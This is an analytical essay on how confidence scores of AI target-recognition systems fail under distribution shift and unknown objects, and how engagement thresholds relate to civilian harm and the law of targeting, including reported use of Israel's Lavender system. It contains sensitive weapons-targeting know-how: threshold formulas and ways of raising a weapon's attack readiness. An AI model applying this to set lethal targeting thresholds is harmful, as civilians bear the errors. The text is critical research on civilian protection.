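The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all bins, is 7.2 percentage points. Going by the scores in the top bin, 18 of its 600 answers should be wrong, but 72 are. A weapon that attacks only at high scores depends on the top bin alone, so the gap in that bin matters more than the average.

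Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that errors of this size were normal, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10%. Accuracy had improved over the preceding years while calibration had got worse. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% and a far more accurate 110-layer one had 16.5%. Their explanation is that training rewards high scores for the correct class, so a large network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training result by pushing the scores closer to 1.

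According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), ECE can be substantially biased and depends on how testers draw the bins. Useless software can also get a perfect ECE. If 10% of the vehicles on a road are military, a program that gives every vehicle a 0.1 probability of being military is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a tank from a bus. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if military, 0 if not), penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate military from civilian vehicles.

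A confidence score is also calibrated only for a particular mix of objects. In the earlier road example, two in three reports of a military vehicle were right when 10% of the vehicles were military, but only 27% were right when 2% were, so no single score is calibrated for both. The correction is simple if only the base rate has changed and the new rate is known, though in a war zone the new rate is often a guess. The odds that the report is right were 2 to 1, and they change in proportion to the odds of meeting a military vehicle, which fell from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49. The new odds are 2 × (1/49) / (1/9) ≈ 0.37, which is a probability of 0.27.

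### Temperature scaling and its limits

The simplest way to calibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 brings the scores closer together. With T = 2, the tank's score falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Developers choose the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled images kept out of the training. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of a small set of images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling still works well, cutting the ECE of a standard network on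 the simpler CIFAR-10 photographs from 4.2% to 1.1%.

Temperature scaling does nothing about the harvester, whose score falls from 0.936 to 0.736 and is still higher than the tank's.

Temperature scaling also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the images used for training, calibration and testing all come from the same distribution. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on clear images, and developers choose T so that its average score is 0.9. In fog its accuracy falls to 60%, but if the differences between its logits shrink only a little, the same T might still produce an average score of 0.85. The score is too high because the developers chose T using only clear images.

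In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted the CIFAR-10 test images in 80 ways, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) for each. For an uncorrected network, the median ECE was 0.127, and a quarter of the distortions gave 0.288 or more. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 0.049 and 0.180, but the scores were still far off under the stronger distortions. On ad-click data, it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

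The problem persists in newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that corrections of this kind work well under mild distortion but quickly lose their effect as it gets stronger. Under severe distortion, they can leave a network worse calibrated than no correction would. After correction, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than older ones, even under severe distortion.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested satellite-image models under increasing cloud, is the closest case to a weapon's view from above. At a moderate level of cloud, temperature scaling left one group of models' expected calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. The temperature was fitted on clear images, as it would have to be if developers had no labelled cloudy ones.

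Developers could refit T with enough labelled images from the new conditions, but a force that has just entered new terrain and faces new equipment is unlikely to have such images.

### Score cut-offs and distances

Unknown objects need a different kind of check, because every label the classifier can give them is wrong. Researchers test such checks by leaving a class out of training and measuring how well a warning signal separates images of that class from images of familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

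The simplest check is a cut-off that rejects any object whose highest score is too low. Developers can set it to keep, say, 95% of known objects, and it will keep roughly the same share of new objects of the same kind in the same conditions. There is no such guarantee for unknown objects. The cut-off catches them only if they score lower than known ones, and the harvester did not.

In *Open Horizons* (2025), a cut-off strict enough to reject 95% of unknown images also rejected 87% of known images with one common network and 40% with a stronger one. The energy score, a variant that uses the overall size of the logits and so keeps some information that softmax discards, rejected only slightly fewer known images (85% and 38%).

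A second approach looks inside the network. Before computing logits, a network turns the image into a long list of numbers, its features, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Images of similar objects tend to lie close together there. If z is the point for a new image and μ_c is the average point of the training images of class c, the warning signal is the distance to the nearest average,

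d(x) = min_c ‖z − μ_c‖.

Distance methods rely on unknown objects lying far from all known classes. But the network learned features that separate the known classes from one another, and these may not include the features that distinguish a new object. No theorem guarantees a detection rate. In *Open Horizons*, distance methods performed close to chance with two of the networks (48% to 53%) and reached about 88% with the third, so a good result with one network is weak evidence of how they will perform with another.

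### Unknown classes in radar images

Shaya's test with gaps in the training data left out the scores, but a study of ships examined them. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, took two collections of satellite radar images, left out one of three types of civilian ship at a time, and tested several warning signals with six pretrained networks. The table gives the AUROC of the best network for each signal. (Dropout is a cheap relative of the ensembles described below.)

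| Collection | Unknown type | Softmax score | Dropout | Distance to class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

In three of the six tests, the softmax score was worse than chance at separating known ships from unknown ones, even with the best network. Unknown ships tended to get higher scores, so a cut-off would have rejected the known ships first. The distance-based score did better overall, but it detected unknown tankers well in one collection and not at all in the other.

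High accuracy on known types did not mean that a network could spot unknown ones. With fishing boats left out of FUSARShip, a network labelled 98% of the remaining ships correctly, yet the best softmax result for spotting the fishing boats was 42.1%. Awais and colleagues also found that distance was often useless for catching mistakes between known types. A recogniser therefore needs separate checks for unknown objects and for confusion between known types. The table shows the best of six networks, selected after testing, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect worse results.

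Evidence on military vehicles is thinner. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained networks on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types. More training images per type made the networks considerably better at detecting the vehicle types left out, but hardly better at detecting other unfamiliar radar images. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns that a fixed cut-off becomes less accurate as a radar recogniser is exposed to more new kinds of target, and eventually stops filtering them out.

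### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The system averages their scores. If five networks give "tank" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.55, and the disagreement among the networks is also a warning.

In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles performed best under distortion. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single network had an ECE of 0.164 or more on the worst quarter of distortions, while an ensemble of ten had an ECE of 0.053 or more on its worst quarter. Five networks provided most of the benefit, but they need about five times the computing of one, which is a real drawback on a small drone.

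Ensembles do not guarantee reliable confidence scores. They work if the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, but networks trained on the same data can learn the same faults, such as relying on the background. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles only partly reduced the miscalibration under cloud.

Dropout approximates an ensemble with one network by repeating the calculation several times with random parts of the network switched off. It did well in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues but performed close to chance on the ships. Awais and colleagues attribute the poor result to having applied dropout only to the small final part of each network.

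### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee about its answers. It works with any trained classifier and returns a set of labels, such as {tank, lorry}, instead of a single one.

Suppose developers have 99 labelled calibration images that were not used in training, and accept that the prediction set will miss the true label 10% of the time. For each image, they subtract the score of its true class from 1, which gives a large number when the network did badly. They sort the 99 numbers and call the 90th smallest q. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at least 1 − q.

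The reasoning behind this is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its own number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90, and hence that the set contains the true label, is therefore at least 90%. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, developers take the number in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ (rounding up), which gives

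P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a poor network produces larger sets. But it requires the data to be exchangeable, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) notes, meaning that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the probabilities. Images from a test range are not exchangeable with images from next month's front line, nor are images of ordinary vehicles exchangeable with images of decoys that an enemy has chosen to deceive the software.

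The guarantee also does not cover unknown objects, whose true label is not in any set. If q is 0.9, the sets contain all classes with a score of at least 0.1. The tank from the first table gets the set {tank, lorry} and the harvester gets {tank}, so a reader would think the harvester had been identified more clearly than the tank.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over both the new data and the choice of calibration data, as *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) explains. Coverage with a particular calibration set can therefore fall below 90%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a stricter guarantee that limits how often this happens.

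The average can also be met when the sets are wrong for every member of a class. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, the sets could omit "ambulance" for every one of them and still contain the true label 90% of the time. Errors can also be concentrated in sets with one label, which are the ones a weapon would act on. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets have one label and 100 of these are wrong, while the 600 larger sets all contain the true label. The guarantee holds, but a quarter of the single-label sets are wrong.

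Sets with more than one label are common in practice. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the methods that reliably reached the target coverage typically needed two or three labels per image. If a weapon's classifier returns a set containing both "tank" and "lorry", that is a reason not to attack.

Conformal methods can also enlarge the boxes a detector draws so that a chosen share of them contain the whole object. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) raised the share of detected signals that lay entirely inside their boxes from 11% to 92%, against a target of 90%. These figures exclude signals that the detector missed altogether.

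Researchers have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of shift by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This requires calibration data that include such images, so a set of only summer images cannot be reweighted to cover snow. The correct label for a given image must also be the same in the new place.

### Unknown objects with near-certain scores

The unknown objects that matter most for a weapon are those that get very high scores, because no sensible cut-off will reject them. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied these separately. They used photographs of bird species, aircraft variants and the varied objects in ImageNet, none of which are military data. In each case they trained a classifier on some classes and tested it on others that looked similar. For aircraft,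 they trained it on 50 variants and tested it on 50 others.

The classifier scored some unknown images at 0.99 or higher. Of these, 71% for birds and 100% for both aircraft and ImageNet passed an ordinary score cut-off and so received a known label.

Chen, Xiao and Fang's own method tests whether there is enough evidence to assign the image to the proposed class. It checks how close the image lies to training examples of that class in feature space, whether another class fits almost as well, whether the nearest neighbours carry the same label, and how the distances to the class averages compare. The weakest result counts, so doing well on one check cannot make up for failing another. A further measure records how much of the image's features falls outside the patterns common to all the known classes. The researchers set the method up without using any unknown images, as weapon developers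 would also have to.

This cut the accepted share at scores of 0.99 or higher to 30% for birds, 3% for aircraft and 47% for ImageNet.

The method also rejected many known images: 41% of the birds, 70% of the aircraft and 24% of the ImageNet images. Some of the improvement comes from this strictness alone. Chen and colleagues tested this by tightening the ordinary cut-off until it rejected just as many known images. Of the unknown images scored at 0.9 or higher, the tightened cut-off accepted 26%, 33% and 85%, in the same order, while the new method accepted 20%, 7% and 34%. The best existing method, which also looks for features outside the known patterns, came close to the new one with 25%, 10% and 36%.

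A stronger network did not solve the problem. On the aircraft images, with an ordinary cut-off, switching to a newer network raised the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%. It also raised the share of accepted unknowns, among those scored at 0.9 or higher, from 48% to 87%. Features that recognise a type of aircraft well also respond to closely related types.

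It is unknown how far these figures apply to infrared or radar images of vehicles. But the mechanism is not specific to birds or aircraft, and a civilian lorry built on the same chassis as an army lorry is the same kind of close lookalike.

### The errors that remain when a system declines

A system that can decline uncertain cases has two results to report. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting one against the other for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. These are three points on the curve for the 1,000 answers in the calibration table:

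| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 206 of 1,000 | 20.6% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 137 of 850 | 16.1% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 72 of 600 | 12.0% |

Declining 40% of the cases removes nearly two thirds of the errors, but one in eight of the remaining answers is still wrong. A flatter curve would mean the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and declining more cases would achieve little.

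The idea of letting a classifier decline cases goes back to a 1957 paper on character recognition by Chow, who assigned a penalty to each declined case. If the penalty is 1 for each error and γ for each declined case, the average penalty is Rφ + γ(1 − φ), where R is the selective risk (the error rate on accepted cases) and φ is the coverage (the fraction of cases accepted). Researchers who do not want to choose a value for γ often report the area under the whole risk-coverage curve instead.

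Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, consider the area under the curve seriously flawed because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.49, but the order and the curve stay the same. A recogniser can therefore have an excellent curve and scores that are badly wrong as probabilities. An engagement threshold is a probability, so a weapon that compares its score with one needs calibrated scores as well as a good curve.

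The curve also holds only for the mix of objects in the test. Suppose 100 unknown vehicles are added to the 1,000 known ones, and 60 of them score above the 0.9 cut-off. The system then gives 660 answers, of which 72 + 60 = 132 are wrong, so the selective risk rises from 12% to 20%. Coverage is still 60% (660 of 1,100), so an operator who tracked only how often the system declined to answer would see no change.

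## How sure a weapon must be before it attacks

Even if a recogniser's scores were perfectly calibrated, someone would still have to decide what score is high enough to attack. That threshold depends on how much worse it is to hit a civilian vehicle than to miss a military one. When real targets are rare, a high probability is also harder to reach than most people expect.

### When real targets are rare

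Suppose that 2,000 vehicles use a road in a day, 20 of them military and 1,980 civilian. A recogniser with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 19 of the military vehicles and about 20 of the civilian ones, so about half the vehicles it flags are civilian. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without lowering the detection rate, it flags about two civilian vehicles, and the civilian share falls to about 9%.

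Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any road. With base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

P(military | flagged) = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)].

The numerator is the share of all vehicles that are military and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are civilian and flagged. For the first recogniser, this gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 0.49.

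The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × d/f.

The likelihood ratio, d/f, measures how many times more often the software flags a military vehicle than a civilian one. Here it is 95, so a flag raises the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:99 to 95:99, slightly worse than even.

Even a perfect detection rate would raise the military share of flagged vehicles only from 49% to 50%. Raising that share to 99% would require a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which allows about one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles. A commander can nearly reach 99% with the original software by choosing a place where half the vehicles are military, because the odds that a flagged vehicle is military are then 95 to 1.

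The base rate can also fall during an attack. Suppose the weapon destroys some of the military vehicles and most of the others drive off, leaving five. The first recogniser would then flag about five military vehicles and still flag 20 civilian ones. Four in five of its targets would be civilian, even though its error rates had not changed.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let W be the cost of a wrongful attack, M the cost of missing a real target, and p the probability that the object is a valid target. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

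(1 − p)W < pM, which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

If W = 99 and M = 1, the engagement threshold is 0.99. A flag from the better of the two recognisers on the road means a probability of only 0.91, so a weapon that follows this rule attacks nothing there on a single flag.

The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful attack is relative to a missed target. A threshold of t implies that a wrongful attack is t/(1 − t) times as bad, or 99 times as bad at 0.99, nine times at 0.9 and equally bad at 0.5. A force that sets a threshold therefore implicitly puts a value on civilian life, even if it refuses to do so explicitly.

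The threshold applies to each object separately, because an average probability of 0.99 over all attacks could include some objects at 0.6 if enough others were close to certain. The threshold also rises with the harm a mistake would do. If mistakenly hitting a full bus is ten times as bad as hitting a car, the threshold for anything that might be a bus rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The formula leaves out bystanders near a real target, who are covered by the separate legal rule of proportionality.

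### Passing doubtful cases to an operator

A weapon in contact with its operator can defer to the operator instead of attacking or holding fire. Suppose that deferring counts as 0.2 of a missed target, to allow for the delay, the operator's time and the operator's own mistakes. If p is the probability that the target is valid, and a mistaken attack counts as 99 missed targets, then attacking is better than deferring only when (1 − p) × 99 < 0.2, which means p above about 0.998. Holding fire is better than deferring only when p is below 0.2.

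Without an operator, the comparison is again between attacking and holding fire, and the cost-minimising attack threshold drops back to 0.99.

| Probability of a valid target | Operator available | No operator available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 0.2 to 0.99 | Defer | Hold fire |
| 0.99 to 0.998 | Defer | **Attack** |
| Above 0.998 | Attack | Attack |

A weapon that loses contact with its operator holds fire on most doubtful objects, but attacks those with p between 0.99 and 0.998. At p = 0.995, the expected loss is 0.2 for deferring, 0.495 for attacking and 0.995 for holding fire, so the weapon attacks if it cannot defer, even though it has no new information about the object. A weapon that only minimises expected loss therefore attacks more readily when it cannot reach anyone, and the largest risk of error it accepts rises from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 100.

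A rule could forbid this by keeping the attack threshold at 0.998 whether or not an operator is available. Out of 1,000 objects with a 0.995 probability of being real targets, the weapon would then miss 995 real targets to avoid five wrongful attacks, which at W = 99 are as bad as 495 missed targets. Keeping the threshold at 0.998 treats one wrongful attack as being as bad as about 494 missed targets. A critic could reply that anyone who accepts that figure should use it everywhere, including for weapons such as the Harpy, which never refer a particular radar to an operator.

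The better arguments for the rule are about p rather than W. The difference between 0.99 and 0.998 is smaller than the calibration error that remained even after a successful correction on simple photographs, so a weapon cannot reliably determine which side of the threshold an object is on. Contact often fails because an enemy is jamming it, and that enemy may also be using decoys, which make the estimate of p less trustworthy. Without the rule, a commander who found the operators too cautious could also get more attacks by switching off the link.

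These reasons justify a general ban on lowering the threshold when contact is lost. Defence against incoming missiles may need an exception, because holding fire can kill a ship's crew, but a commander can authorise that before the weapon is switched on. (What the weapon should do instead of attacking is a matter for its lost-link policy.)

### Ten looks at the same vehicle

A weapon's software can try to reach a high confidence threshold by checking the same target repeatedly. Suppose that each check has a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning the software reports "military" five times as often for a military vehicle as for a civilian one. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, one report raises the probability to about 5%. If the software multiplies the ratios of successive video frames, the probability passes 99% at the sixth frame, which takes a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second.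 Ten frames give a combined likelihood ratio of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million.

Multiplying the error probabilities of individual frames is correct only if the errors are independent. Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because the frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If the readings are normally distributed and each pair has the same correlation ρ, then n frames with the same reading are worth

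n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent looks. With ρ = 0.9, ten frames are worth 1.1 looks, and the combined likelihood ratio is about 6 instead of almost 10 million. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.8 looks and the ratio is about 19. No number of frames could then be worth more than two looks, or a ratio of 25.

Civilian vehicles that fool the software every time also limit how high the probability can go. If one in a hundred does so, as in the earlier example of repeated looks, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, however many looks the software takes. On this road, the probability would then be at most about 50%. For it to pass 0.99, fewer than about one civilian vehicle in 10,000 could fool the software every time.

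Developers can avoid wrongly treating frames as independent by testing whole sequences instead of single frames. If they film many civilian vehicles and count how often the system classifies all ten frames in a sequence as "military", the result already accounts for the dependence between frames, at least for the kinds of vehicle and conditions in the test.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone planning or ordering an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the targets are military objectives and that the protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that this duty governs the attacker's conduct, not the result. Governments negotiating the protocol rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers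 to ensure correct identification, because they thought it unrealistic. Feasible steps are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. An attacker who took all feasible steps and still hit a civilian lorry has not necessarily broken this rule.

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps. The duty to verify applies to each particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry.

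With a weapon like the Harpy, people decide before launch which kind of target is lawful and how certain the match must be, and leave much of the remaining verification to the weapon. Sari concludes that, at launch, nobody can finish verifying a target that is still unknown. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that operators must finish verifying it before launch. If Sari is right, the engagement threshold is part of legal verification, and a weapon that attacks below it attacks an unverified target.

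The protocol also sets two presumptions for cases of doubt. Article 50 requires attackers to consider a person a civilian. Article 52 requires them to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The wording of Article 52 covers doubt about how a civilian object is being used, while doubt about whether a lorry belongs to an army falls mainly under the duty to verify.

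The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military manual now contains a similar presumption. The 2015 version denied that any such presumption existed. Schmitt, a law professor at West Point who had criticised the 2015 text, welcomes the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He also warns against reading the presumption as a ban on attacking whenever any doubt remains, which he says its drafters never intended.

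For a weapon, the presumptions settle what to do when there is no evidence either way. If a sensor fails or the software cannot classify an object, the default has to be to hold fire. They do not settle how much evidence is enough, and Sari's survey shows that governments disagree about this:

| Source | How much certainty or doubt |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Even "slight doubt" calls for more information |
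| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is military |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a numerical threshold, a probability above 50%. The first recogniser on the road, at 49%, just fails it. The second, at 91%, passes, but lawyers could disagree about whether 91% amounts to "reasonable certainty".

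The duty to do everything feasible also affects when a weapon should defer to its operator. If the weapon can reach its operator quickly, asking is feasible, so attacking at 0.995 without asking may breach Article 57 even if 0.995 would otherwise be certain enough. When the link fails, asking is no longer feasible, and by the same reasoning the attack may be lawful. The treaty therefore doesn't clearly forbid lowering the threshold when the link fails, and a ban would probably need a new rule or a national policy. But the duty also applies to planners, who know before launch that the link may fail, and a second pass or a decision to wait may still be feasible.

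### Doubt as a number

The strongest argument for stating the required certainty as a number is that the weapon's software will contain one anyway. If the law requires only that an attack be reasonable, an engineer still has to choose the confidence score at which the weapon attacks, perhaps without a lawyer seeing it. Reviewers can question a written threshold before the weapon is used and compare it with the results afterwards, which they cannot easily do with a commander's sense of certainty.

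Many lawyers nevertheless reject a single number. *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) objects to treating certainty as a point on a scale that an attacker must reach. Schmitt argues that soldiers rarely decide this way, and that what matters is whether the attacker is confident enough in the circumstances. Sari likewise calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. Another post in the Articles of War series notes that the US manual disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

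These objections count against a single confidence threshold for all attacks. They are weaker against a threshold set for one weapon, one class of target and one place, because many of the circumstances are then known in advance.

Another objection is that a confidence score may measure the wrong thing. Human Rights Watch warns against treating "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment" in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* gives the example of a civilian truck loaded with building supplies. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. A recogniser's score covers the first three steps at best. If each of the four judgements were independently right 99% of the time, all four would be right only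 about 96% of the time.

The source of the probability also matters. Suppose 995 of every 1,000 vehicles in an area are military. The cost formula would then permit an attack on a vehicle nobody had examined, because its probability of being military is 0.995. The law would forbid the attack, because the attacker has to verify the particular object. Sari cites the Dragomir Milošević case, in which an international appeals court refused to judge attacks lawful based on the character of the zones where they took place. A commander can use a favourable base rate to reduce errors, but must still examine the target.

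A weapon must not attack when its confidence score is below the threshold. The threshold is less useful as permission to attack, because an attack may still be unlawful for reasons that the score doesn't capture.

Trabucco and Heller give no number for how sure a weapon must be, so they would also ask how well soldiers identify targets. They report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Soldiers expecting to meet the enemy also tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. The casualty and vehicle figures show that human errors are serious, but they leave out the targets that soldiers identified correctly, so they don't give an error rate. They therefore can't show whether a weapon with a threshold of 0.99 would do better or worse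 than soldiers, which Trabucco and Heller treat as an open empirical question.

### Military need and who sets the threshold

Schmitt holds that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. The formula agrees with this, since raising M lowers the threshold. With W still at 99, the threshold falls to 0.90 for a target 11 times as valuable as the ordinary one, and to 0.50 for a target 99 times as valuable.

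The formula sets no lower limit on the threshold. If a target were 990 times as valuable, the threshold would be 0.09, and the weapon could attack an object that was 91% likely to be civilian. Norway's standard would rule this out, and such an attack seems inconsistent with a presumption of civilian status. Schmitt's own test, whether a reasonable attacker would proceed, probably excludes this extreme case but doesn't set a specific limit.

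His approach can also raise the threshold. He would discount a target's value, M, by the chance that destroying it achieves nothing. If destroying a command vehicle disrupts the enemy only half the time, M is halved and the threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.995. The threshold also rises if a mistake is expected to do more harm.

Letting the threshold vary is dangerous because the people who estimate a target's value are usually the people who want to attack it. Urgency is also easy to claim and hard for anyone else to check at the time. But a fixed threshold would be either too low for a road full of civilian traffic or too high for a ship under missile attack.

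Governments could set a minimum confidence level for each kind of weapon and target after legal review, and commanders could raise it for a particular mission. A commander who wanted to go below the minimum would need approval from a higher authority before launch. The software should not lower the minimum during flight, because a recogniser cannot measure a target's value to a campaign.

Manufacturers currently leave some of these choices to their customers. According to Sari, the maker of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with target recognition, lets the user's rules determine whether the bomb may attack another object if it cannot find its assigned target. Two armies could therefore use the same bomb under very different standards.

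The ICRC prefers to restrict what autonomous weapons may target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed to governments discussing a treaty on these weapons, proposes banning those that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. The attack would be unlawful even if the recogniser identified the bus perfectly.

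This proposal removes a kind of doubt that no threshold on a recognition score can address. Armies would also need a threshold to limit ordinary misidentification, because software that may attack only tanks can still mistake a tractor for one.

### Lavender and the effect of moving a cut-off

The best-known dispute about a threshold concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza for suspected links to armed groups. Woodcock and Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describe a score from 1 to 100 for each person and a threshold above which people become targets. The results go to planners, and aircraft or ground forces carry out any attack, so Lavender is a decision aid rather than a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites reports that military officers set the threshold.

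*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first detailed account of the Israeli army's Lavender system, based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, although it was known to be wrong about 10% of the time. Ynet adds that, according to the sources, the army approved wide use of the system after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate. If the sample was representative of everyone marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked wrongly.

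The army disputes this account. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In October 2026 it responded to *Naza*, a documentary Abraham co-directed. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the army again denied letting AI select targets. The army also said that the film relied on anonymous and uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence staff, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026).

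Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The presentation makes it hard to believe that the army had only a database, but it doesn't show how officers used the scores in the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

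Whatever the truth about Lavender, the effect of lowering the cut-off on such a list can be calculated. The invented figures below are for a population of one million, 20,000 of whom belong to an armed group.

| Cut-off | Members marked | Others marked | Share of marked people who are not members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 17,000 | 8,000 | 32% |

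At the lowest cut-off, almost a third of the people on the list are not members, even though the false alarm rate is only 0.8%. The rate is low because it is a share of all 980,000 non-members. Each time the cut-off is lowered, the names added include a larger share of non-members than the list as a whole. Lowering it from 80 to 70 adds 9,000 people, of whom 6,000 are not members.

An accuracy figure from a sample applies only to the cut-off used to draw that sample. If officers measured 90% accuracy at one cut-off and later lowered it, the figure would no longer hold, and it would be most misleading for the people just added. A 90% figure is also low for a decision to kill. If nothing else identified the targets, attacking people with a 0.9 probability of being fighters would treat one wrongful killing as no worse than missing nine fighters, before counting any bystanders. The army's claim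 of independent checks matters because effective checks would raise that probability before an attack. However, Abraham's sources described checks of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

A cut-off can also fall without anyone deciding that more mistakes are acceptable. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Lavender as ranking people and flagging those with the highest scores, and an intelligence officer quoted by Ynet spoke of constant pressure to provide more targets. When a headquarters asks for a fixed number of new names each day, analysts have to go further down the ranking, so the cut-off depends on how many targets are demanded.

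A fixed cut-off does not guarantee a fixed standard. Human Rights Watch points to a book by the commander of Unit 8200 that describes a "target machine" very similar to Israel's Lavender system, in which repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise suspicion. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. If Lavender used such signs, obeying the order could have pushed civilians above the cut-off, even if no officer had changed it.

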